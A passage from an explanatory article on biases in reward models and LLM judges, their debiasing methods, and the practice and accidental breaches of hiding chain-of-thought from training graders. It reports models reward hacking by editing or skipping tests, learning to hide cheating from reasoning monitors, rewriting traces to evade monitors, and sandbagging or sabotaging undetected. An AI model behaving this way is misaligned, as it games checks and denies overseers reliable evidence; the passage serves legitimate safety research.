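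Length may also account for much of the effect. On another dataset, the rewriting raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% and Mistral's from 34.7% to 54.7%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length, the rates fell to 27.9% and 36.1%. The cuts removed roughly nine tenths of the increase, yet Lai and colleagues conclude from the remainder that length isn't the main cause. Some of the reduction may have come from losing the biased text itself, so it's unclear how much length contributed.

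BiasScope also relies on the judge's explanations to find possible biases. Judges swayed by an author label hardly ever mentioned it, so the teacher would be unlikely to identify labels as a source of bias. The method is better suited to finding biases toward features of the answer that judges openly praise.

Biases found in one judge can affect others. Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 difficult pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them and Doubao-Seed-1.6 in 20.4%. They kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong with the answers in both orders, so these figures don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary grading.

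A developer can't delete most of the features BiasScope finds, because they are part of the answer. For example, an unusual claim may be what the judge has to assess. BiasScope's list is therefore more useful for deciding which features to test, or which ones to train a judge to ignore.

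## Can a reward model be trained to ignore what it still sees?

Deletion can't remove an answer's length or formatting, or an opinion in the prompt if the question depends on it. The alternative is to train the reward model so that these features stop affecting its score.

### How a reward model learns to favour length

Developers fit a reward model r by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), it is

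L = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss is low when preferred answers score well above rejected ones, whatever the raters' reasons were.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and one of the two is longer.

| | Pairs | Raters choose the accurate answer | Raters choose the longer answer |
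|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer is longer | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Accurate answer is shorter | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The longer answer wins 70 times out of 100. Suppose the reward model gives *a* points for accuracy and *b* points for being the longer answer. The loss is lowest when σ(*a* + *b*) = 0.90 and σ(*a* − *b*) = 0.60, which gives *a* = 1.30 and *b* = 0.90. Length then adds about two thirds as many points as accuracy.

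These raters favour length, since they choose the accurate answer less often when it is short. But a reward model can learn to favour length even from raters who don't care about it. If the accurate answer were longer in all 100 pairs, the data would determine only the sum a + b, and a model that scored only length would fit as well as one that scored only accuracy. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for any surface feature perfectly correlated with quality.

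Training a policy magnifies the problem. Suppose two equally accurate answers start out equally likely. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, the optimal policy would make the longer one about 7,800 times as likely as the other. If the reward model also gave 0.90 points for each further increase in length, two increases would outweigh a factual error.

In real preference data, raters also preferred the longer answer more often, in about 60% of the 700,000 comparisons that Liu and colleagues used and in 66% of the test comparisons in *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary reward model trained by Chen and colleagues matched the raters' choice on 86.8% of pairs where raters chose the longer answer, but on only 39.3% where they chose the shorter one.

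A reward model can learn in the same way to favour bold text, bullet points or a stock opening such as "Sure, here is the response:". It can also pick up raters' preference for answers that agree with the user.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

The most direct remedy is to add pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature and label them as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

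−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest at Δ = 0. A model with Δ = 0 on every such pair would meet the earlier definition of isolation for that feature. In the example, adding 100 ties between equally accurate long and short answers lowers b from 0.90 to 0.35, and adding 1,000 lowers it to 0.05. The value of accuracy stays between 1.2 and 1.3. The raters' original choices keep b from reaching zero.

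Because it is so hard to change only an answer's length, RRM mixes up existing questions and answers instead of rewriting them:

1. It takes a question with its preferred and rejected answers, and adds the answers to two other questions chosen at random.
2. It pairs each of the question's own answers with an answer to another question and labels the question's own answer the winner, even if raters had originally rejected it.
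3. It pairs answers that both belong to other questions and labels them a tie.

In the new pairs, the winner is no more likely than the loser to be long or full of bold text, so relevance to the question predicts which answer wins and these features no longer do.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B. On RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in mathematics and coding, which could explain why reasoning accuracy didn't improve but doesn't explain why it fell.

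Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also teach the reward model which features should count. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. Ties come from placing two answers under an irrelevant question. The full loss is

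L = −Σ log σ(Δ) − λ Σ ½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where the first sum covers the original and rewritten pairs, the second covers the ties, and λ = 1 in the experiments.

When Srivastava and colleagues trained pairwise models on the same data, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, RRM 82.5% and an ordinary model 81.2%. With Bradley–Terry models, Crome's lead over RRM shrank to 2 points, and RRM did better on difficult chat questions. reWordBench alters RewardBench's text in 23 ways that preserve its meaning, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat the other models on 21 of these changes, but they still lowered its accuracy by about 20%, compared with 22% for RRM, so both models are still far from ignoring changes that don't affect meaning.

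### Agreement with the user

Swapping questions is poorly suited to removing a preference for agreement. An answer moved to an unrelated question no longer agrees or disagrees with anything the user said, so labelling it a tie teaches the model nothing about agreement. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) defines the artifact it aims to remove as independent of the prompt, which would also exclude agreement, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt.

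A developer could instead keep the answers the same and change the opinion in the prompt. One prompt might read "I'm sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Is it?" and another "I doubt the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Is it?" The accurate answer should outscore the inaccurate one by the same margin under both. Another option is to add a penalty to the loss when scores depend on a listed feature, such as sycophancy, as Wang and colleagues do.

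### Splitting the score in two

ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. During training, their sum has to predict the raters' choices. The loss adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = L_BT(r_Q + r_L) + λ₁[|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)] + λ₂|w_Q · w_L|.

The first added term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation with length towards one. The second pushes w_Q and w_L, the weight vectors that turn the model's internal representation into the two scores, towards being perpendicular. Once the reward model is trained, the developer discards the length score r_L and trains the policy on the quality score r_Q alone.

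The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while agreement with raters fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, the quality score still agreed with raters far more often when they chose the longer answer (82.4%) than the shorter one (45.4%). Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, which implies that the quality score was higher for the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

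ODIN computes the correlation between score and length across answers to many different questions, so a score can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favour the longer of two answers to the same question. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a question, so shifting all the scores for one question by the same amount leaves it unchanged. A model could therefore lower its scores on every question that calls for a long answer, which would cancel the overall correlation without changing which answer it prefers. Measuring the correlation separately within each question would rule this out, but it would require several answers per question.

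### The information bottleneck

ODIN needs a feature that a program can measure. An information bottleneck instead limits how much the reward model's internal representation retains about the answers in general. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced this to reward modelling, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended it. In its basic form, the model maximises

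I(S; Y) − κ I(S; X),

where X is the input, S is the internal representation and Y is the rater's choice. I(S; Y) is the mutual information between S and Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The coefficient κ sets the price of retaining information. In the usual implementation, the model adds noise to its representation and pays a penalty for making any part of it precise, so it keeps only details that help enough with predicting the raters' choices.

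This should remove accidental quirks of the training data, but it won't necessarily remove a feature that raters reward. In the example with 100 pairs, knowing which answer is longer gives 0.12 bits of information about the rater's choice. Length adds 0.09 bits to what accuracy predicts, while accuracy adds 0.21 bits to what length predicts. A high enough κ might remove length before accuracy, but it could also remove evidence about quality that seldom decides a comparison, such as a subtle factual error.

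Miao and colleagues also use the representation to detect reward hacking. They found that hacked answers lay unusually far from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. They measure this with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where s represents the new answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier ones. They flag an answer if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the earlier answers. A rising share of flagged answers can tell the developer to stop training. A penalty on large distances can also discourage the policy from producing such answers.

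The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets. But GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, so the method may miss tricks that also fool GPT-4. The distance penalty could also discourage answers that are unusual because they are better than anything the policy wrote before.

### Training policies against the repaired models

Chen and colleagues tested ODIN by using it to train Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so they compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when training with the ordinary model included a length penalty and a wider search for good settings. In a small study,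 eight students also preferred the answers from ODIN's policies.

To compare reward models, Liu and colleagues used each one to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. They then trained a policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy to favour the better answer in each pair. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, which compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled rate is adjusted statistically to remove the judge's preference for longer answers.

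| Reward model | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2. The policy trained with RRM wrote much shorter answers than the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and still won slightly more often. The training pairs labeled as ties made little difference, so most of the benefit came from pairing a question's own answers with answers to other questions.

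Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of pairs gives a policy little opportunity to find new weaknesses in the reward model. Srivastava and colleagues' tests of Crome gave even less, because they trained no policy. They generated up to 32 answers per question and selected the one each reward model scored highest. With 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's in 22%, with the rest tied. With four answers, the figures were 28% and 14%. Crome thus kept its advantage of about two to one as the number of answers grew.

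Miao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, and in GPT-4's comparisons, policies trained with their bottleneck did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Adding the distance penalty helped further. Long training runs remain the most important test, because the policy described earlier needed at least 700,000 verdicts to learn to fool several judges, far more than choosing among 32 answers provides.

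### Where bias appears inside a judge

If a bias has a recognisable form inside a model, a developer might be able to remove it there. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for such forms in LLM judges. They made versions of answers to 4,500 questions with positive or negative cues of seven types, including length, tone and claims about what earlier reviewers thought. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

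Negative cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Positive cues had much smaller effects and sometimes lowered scores too. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave lower scores to answers with a note saying most reviewers liked them. Human annotators rated the altered answers about as good as the originals for the six cue types that Xu and colleagues checked.

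The researchers then examined the hidden states of three open models. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, each type of cue shifted the hidden state along a few characteristic directions, about three to five in a late layer. The shifts became more distinct in deeper layers, and the other two models showed a similar pattern.

To test whether these directions affect the score, Xu and colleagues changed the hidden state h at one layer to

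h + αv,

where v is the direction associated with a cue and α sets the strength. Adding v while the judge read an unaltered answer lowered the score, as the negative cue itself did. Subtracting v while it read an answer with the cue moved the score back towards its original value. The table shows how much of the cue's distortion of Llama's scores each remedy removed.

| Negative cue | Removed by rewriting the text | Removed by changing the hidden state | Rank correlation with original scores after changing the hidden state |
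|---|---|---|---|
| Claims marked as lacking citations | 11% | 62% | 0.81 |
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 9% | 61% | 0.67 |
| Answer described as unreviewed AI output | 15% | 52% | 0.83 |

Random directions of the same strength shifted scores much less, so disturbing the model does not fully explain the effect. Xu and colleagues describe the difference as at least tenfold, but their figures range from about 6 to 11 times.

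Changing the judge's hidden state therefore removed more than half of the distortion, but it is a poor substitute for deleting the cue when that is possible. A remark about earlier reviewers sits in a separate note, and deleting that note restores the original prompt exactly. Rewriting, the method used for comparison in the table, is a weak baseline for such cues. Changing the hidden state is more promising for features that are part of the answer, such as tone.

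The results also come from answers whose scores had dropped by at least two points because of the cue. In practice, a developer wouldn't know which answers had been affected, and subtracting v from the others might raise their scores unfairly. A detector could help. Xu and colleagues used the hidden state to predict which scores a cue had lowered. On three new benchmarks, their detector correctly ranked an affected score against an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a detector that used only the text.

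Xu and colleagues present the intervention as a way to test causes, not as a finished remedy, and they studied prompted judges rather than reward models. Developers usually build reward models from language models, so similar directions may exist in reward models, but that needs separate testing.

### What should the reward model ignore?

The main objection to training for invariance is that someone must first specify every unwanted feature. ODIN needs a separate score for each one, and BiasScope listed dozens of biases for some judges, so the list could be long.

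Srivastava and colleagues reply that Crome needs a list of what makes an answer good, not a list of every irrelevant feature. The list of good qualities should be much shorter, but someone still has to decide what belongs on it, and a language model that overlooks an attribute such as kindness won't create examples that teach it. Their supporting theorem also assumes that changing a real quality doesn't change the irrelevant features, though they acknowledge that making an answer clearer can change its length.

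RRM avoids both lists by treating a feature as irrelevant if its appeal doesn't depend on the question. This lets a reward model learn that a request for a detailed history should get a longer answer than a request for a date. But a flexible model could satisfy all the tie labels by ignoring length only when answers are off-topic, and keep the raters' bias towards length when answers are on-topic, which is where the bias matters.

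Another difficulty is that length sometimes reflects quality, since a complete proof may need more space than a flawed one. Judges also differ in how they treat length. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found that most of the six judges they tested scored padded answers slightly lower than the originals. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10. The originals had been selected for their high scores, so padding had little room to raise them. Even so, a developer should check that a judge favours longer answers before correcting for length, because the correction could otherwise create the opposite bias.

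In the example with 100 pairs, the longer answer is the accurate one in 60, so the odds that the longer answer is accurate are 1.5 to 1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, those odds would justify giving length a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41 points, less than half of the 0.90 that the reward model learned from the raters. A reward model should give length that much weight only if it can't judge accuracy at all, and no weight if it can judge accuracy perfectly. Most reward models fall somewhere in between.

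A developer could estimate the right weight from answers that experts have checked for accuracy. With ODIN, the developer would then keep a fraction of the length score instead of discarding all of it. This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's finding that the best weight on manipulable information is low but above zero. The developer would have to update the estimate as the policy adapts to it.

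## Why do developers hide a model's reasoning from its training graders, and has the separation held?

A model can also manipulate its own chain of thought, so OpenAI and Anthropic aim to give it no weight in grading. Their training graders are supposed to score a model's actions or answers without reading its reasoning. In 2026, both companies disclosed that some of their graders had read the reasoning anyway.

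### Protecting the grade and protecting the evidence

Hiding the reasoning can make a grade more accurate. In a chain of thought, the model describes its own work, and a line such as "I have now checked every case" may sway a grader just as a claim of success in a closing message does. A confident tone alone may be enough to sway the grader. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) mentions models cheating by stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. The company's system for monitoring training runs did not reliably catch this.

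Developers also hide the reasoning from graders because they read it to find out whether a model is cheating, and they want that evidence to stay reliable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) measured how useful the evidence is. GPT-4o monitored a stronger OpenAI model during its training on coding tasks. The model had learned to pass tests without solving the problem, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by raising an error that made the tests skip. The monitor caught 95% of these cases when it had access to the reasoning, compared with 60% when it had only the actions and outputs.

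If graders reward innocent-looking reasoning, a model can learn to write it regardless of what it then does. A better grader would not solve this problem, because one that always recognised and penalised an intention to cheat would very effectively teach the model not to write that intention down.

The training arithmetic shows what hiding changes. Suppose a model reads a task x, writes reasoning c and then an output y. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the model's weights in proportion to

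R × [∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, c)],

where R is the grader's score, π gives the probability of the reasoning or the output, and ∇ is the direction of change that makes that text more likely. If the grader can't see c, then R depends only on x and y. Training still changes the reasoning, through the first term, but two chains of thought that lead to the same output earn the same reward. The model gains nothing by wording its reasoning more innocently. Once R depends on c as well, it can.

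### What happened when OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose

Baker and colleagues tested this on an agent less capable than OpenAI's best model at the time. They gave it small codebases with some failing tests and rewarded it for making all the tests pass. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but then failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests.

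With ordinary training, the agent soon learned that changing the tests was easier than fixing the code, and it stated this openly in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost all of the cheating.

The researchers then trained another agent that earned reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This agent wrote more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In one example, the agent reasoned about several sensible ways to fix the code and which files to look at, then changed a test so that it would pass.

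To compare the two agents fairly, the researchers also used the monitor as a filter, letting each agent try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the other agent and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among its accepted solutions. Cheating stayed low for the agent trained without the monitor, but midway through training that agent often used all 32 attempts without producing a solution the monitor would accept.

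Developers would struggle to stop training just before the reasoning becomes misleading, because on most real tasks no program can detect cheating. Baker and colleagues could see that point because they had built tasks where a program could detect it. Without such a program, a drop in a monitor's alarms could mean that the model has stopped cheating or that its reasoning no longer reveals the cheating.

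The experiment made hiding easier because the monitor didn't see the agent's actions, so it couldn't notice an edited test. Editing a test also takes little thought, and a more complicated trick might be hard to carry out without reasoning about it in words. The results show that this kind of training can produce misleading reasoning, but not to what extent it would do so with harder tricks or better-informed monitors.

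Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring suggest that a better-informed monitor would also be vulnerable. Researchers took records of cheating that the monitoring reliably caught and had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. None of the tricks fell below the threshold for a severe alert when the model had one attempt, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers the repeated version an unrealistically hard test because it doesn't train against these monitors, but such training would give a model far more than 50 attempts.

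The obvious argument for grading reasoning is that a model rewarded only for results can use bad means to reach them. Baker and colleagues note that earlier researchers generally considered it safer to supervise the intermediate steps. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might grade only part of the reasoning. But they recommend accepting a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat less capable or more expensive model in exchange for reasoning that developers can still use as evidence.

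### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects when training has graded a model's reasoning, and ran it on past training runs. It found that graders had seen the reasoning during parts of the training of several released models. OpenAI published an investigation and shared an early draft with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose assessment appears in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

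For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, where a trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

1. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different prompts.
2. It tracked a monitorability score over the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also reran the training and found no effect on the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
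3. It trained models with deliberate grading of the reasoning to see how much was needed to change it. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning of more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

The monitorability score measures how well a monitor can tell misbehaviour from normal behaviour. OpenAI has released code for it under the name g-mean², along with many of the tests it uses. The name refers to a squared geometric mean, which here is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of normal behaviour that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of normal behaviour would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score zero.

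In the comparison of graders, seeing the reasoning apparently had little effect on the grades, even though notes and labels readily swayed LLM judges in other experiments. Perhaps these graders had clear criteria to apply to the output, or the reasoning seldom contained anything that would change a grade. Either way, the accident gives no sign that seeing the reasoning distorted many grades, and the case for hiding it rests mainly on preserving it as evidence.

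### Could an effect too small to measure still matter?

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added for him about deploying these models. The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect, which had been a real possibility. He still has doubts about rare or weak effects.

A weak effect could escape notice because the graders' prompts are worded differently. If that wording makes two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree on, say, 3% of trajectories, the comparison can't rule out a further 1% of disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have used ten trillion tokens. One per cent of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than all the reinforcement learning in most published research on the subject.

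A small but constant push on the reward can add up over such a run because it does not average out. The reviewer assumes that if reasoning affects the reward by a ten-thousandth of the reward's normal variation, then N attempts change the reasoning about as much as N/10,000 attempts in which reasoning alone decided the reward. He knows of no strong evidence against this but says that researchers at the large companies probably know much more about it.

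He also describes a rarer effect. If the model's reasoning mentioned a misaligned goal, such as a desire for power, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked down only those trajectories, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while keeping it. The monitorability score might not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before.

The review puts these trajectories at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the total, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of that. With the same guess about the length of the run, that is 150 million tokens. The correction makes this scenario somewhat less likely to matter but doesn't affect the calculation for a 1% disagreement.

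The best reply to both concerns is the set of experiments in which OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning, since nearly all of them involved more graded samples than the accidental grading did. They are convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But the reviewer objects that training may change other properties at different speeds, and he would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare mentions of misaligned goals.

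Another option would be to examine the old training records. By the formula given earlier for testing isolation, detecting a 0.1 percentage point rise in disagreement from a normal rate of 3% would take about 480,000 trajectories. Searching the early records for reasoning that mentions such goals, and running both kinds of grader on those trajectories alone, would be far less work. If the grader had been penalising them, a few hundred would probably be enough to show it. The search might also find no such trajectories, and the reviewer thinks OpenAI may already know this from its normal monitoring.

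He estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar material. Even if it did, he expects the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The main loss would be earlier evidence that the model had such goals. A later model trained on its transcripts could also inherit the misalignment without anyone noticing.

How reassuring this is depends partly on trust in OpenAI. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but kept the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer considers the published evidence reasonable if one assumes that OpenAI acted in good faith, but "absolutely not convincing" if it chose what to report in order to look good.

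### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic's accident involved a larger share of training. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases that code included preference models, Anthropic's term for reward models. The affected tasks were using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

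Anthropic says it doesn't know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible. It tested models on SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which suggests slightly more control over what the reasoning reveals. In another test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in that domain.

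Neither result isolates the effect of the exposure, because Mythos Preview is also far more capable than its predecessors. Rerunning part of the training without the error, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, would give better evidence.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that this was not the first such case. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. The same post praised OpenAI for seeming to have prevented the problem, but OpenAI then scanned its past training runs and found that it had not fully done so.

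Redwood suggests that reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received would probably have exposed the larger Anthropic error within a few hours. The chance that such a sample contains at least one affected episode depends heavily on how common the error is:

| Exposure | Share of episodes | Chance of at least one in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% |
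| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% | under 1% |

To have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one episode in 10,000, a developer would need to check about 30,000 episodes, which is best done by a program. The program could apply the isolation test described earlier, changing only the reasoning. Redwood estimates that a process for catching most faulty training environments before use would take a couple of person-weeks to build, though it says it is speculating about how Anthropic works.

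Anthropic might reply that it never relied much on its models' reasoning as evidence. Its risk report expresses little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. Redwood Research accepts that preserving this evidence was not a top priority for Anthropic and doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It mainly worries that a company that repeatedly fails to notice what its graders see may also miss more dangerous mistakes, especially as AI systems take over more of the development work.

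### Spillover from grading outputs

Training can change a model's reasoning even when the grader sees only the output, an effect researchers call spillover. In the formula above, the output and the reasoning have separate terms, but both terms change the same weights. For example, if a grader penalises outputs that express doubts about a task, the model may become less likely to write such doubts anywhere, including in its reasoning.

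Developers train a model's outputs to follow usage policies, and Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this training could also change the model's reasoning. Redwood reports that researchers have since observed this spillover. It is probably strongest when a model doesn't clearly distinguish reasoning from answering. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks this is true of Anthropic's models, which sometimes do their thinking in the output. He guesses that they reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that spillover explains more of this difference than the accidental exposures of reasoning to graders. This is an informed impression, and the two companies' models differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle it.

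Penalizing a model for diverging from its starting point, as the β term in the standard training objective does, may have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models that learned to cheat on coding tasks after being asked not to. The reasoning of the model trained with the penalty did not match its cheating, while that of the model trained without it did. Possibly the reward made cheating worthwhile, while the penalty kept the reasoning close to that of the original model, which would not have planned to cheat. With only two runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

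Developers can also pass changes from one model to the next, because they often begin training by having a new model imitate transcripts from older ones. Anthropic traces the transcripts used for Mythos Preview back through a series of models to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the graders today would not undo what a model has already learned from older ones.

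The way developers use the reasoning can also influence it. OpenAI used its monitor's alerts to find and fix faulty training tasks. Tricks that the monitor missed remain possible, so training may gradually favour tricks that don't appear in the reasoning. Baker and colleagues had no evidence of this and considered the pressure very slight. A penalty for long reasoning, which saves money, could also push a model to do more of its work without writing it down.

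Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover and inheritance have affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did. If so, campaigners and companies that focus only on keeping reasoning away from graders could succeed at that and still lose the evidence they wanted to protect.

### GPT-6 Astra and current policy

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the launch of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling its contents. When researchers asked Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

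Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports how often models complied with instructions to change how they reason, across more than 13,000 tasks. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning and only used its tools.

OpenAI's overview says that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. The loss of monitorability extends beyond those tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, says that the documentation reports this decrease in OpenAI's standard evaluations,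 and that OpenAI also tests models under conditions where nothing encourages them to evade monitoring. However, OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding tasks. The lower number of flags is encouraging, but less so because Astra is also harder to monitor.

These results don't imply that graders saw Astra's reasoning. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, which found that newer models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The study linked this change to growing capability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. According to the study, a model's control over its reasoning shouldn't be treated as proof of deception, because in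 some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Architecture could eventually matter more than grading. OpenAI's Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning no longer appeared in words. There would then be no written reasoning to hide from a grader or show to a monitor.

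OpenAI still calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal, but says it also needs ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on that reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company now tries to combine the two. It evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Measuring monitorability during training could reveal a decline from any cause, including spillover, whereas an audit of graders can reveal only whether they had access to the model's reasoning.

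In its April risk report, Anthropic states a policy of not training against any monitor that reads a model's reasoning or internal activity. The report lists two exceptions: the accidental exposure, and some training transcripts that the company selected with filters that could read the reasoning. Anthropic also keeps its main monitoring and auditing tools out of training and uses separate tests to develop fixes for the problems those tools find.

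Readable reasoning also costs money. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. A company that pays for this alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, has therefore urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Fortune quotes him as saying that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

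## What is lost when information is withheld?

Hiding a model's reasoning from its graders protects the reasoning but may make the grades worse. Removing any other information from a judge's prompt carries the same risk. If good and faulty work look identical in what remains, even a very capable judge can't tell them apart.

### Feedback from a judge that lacks the source

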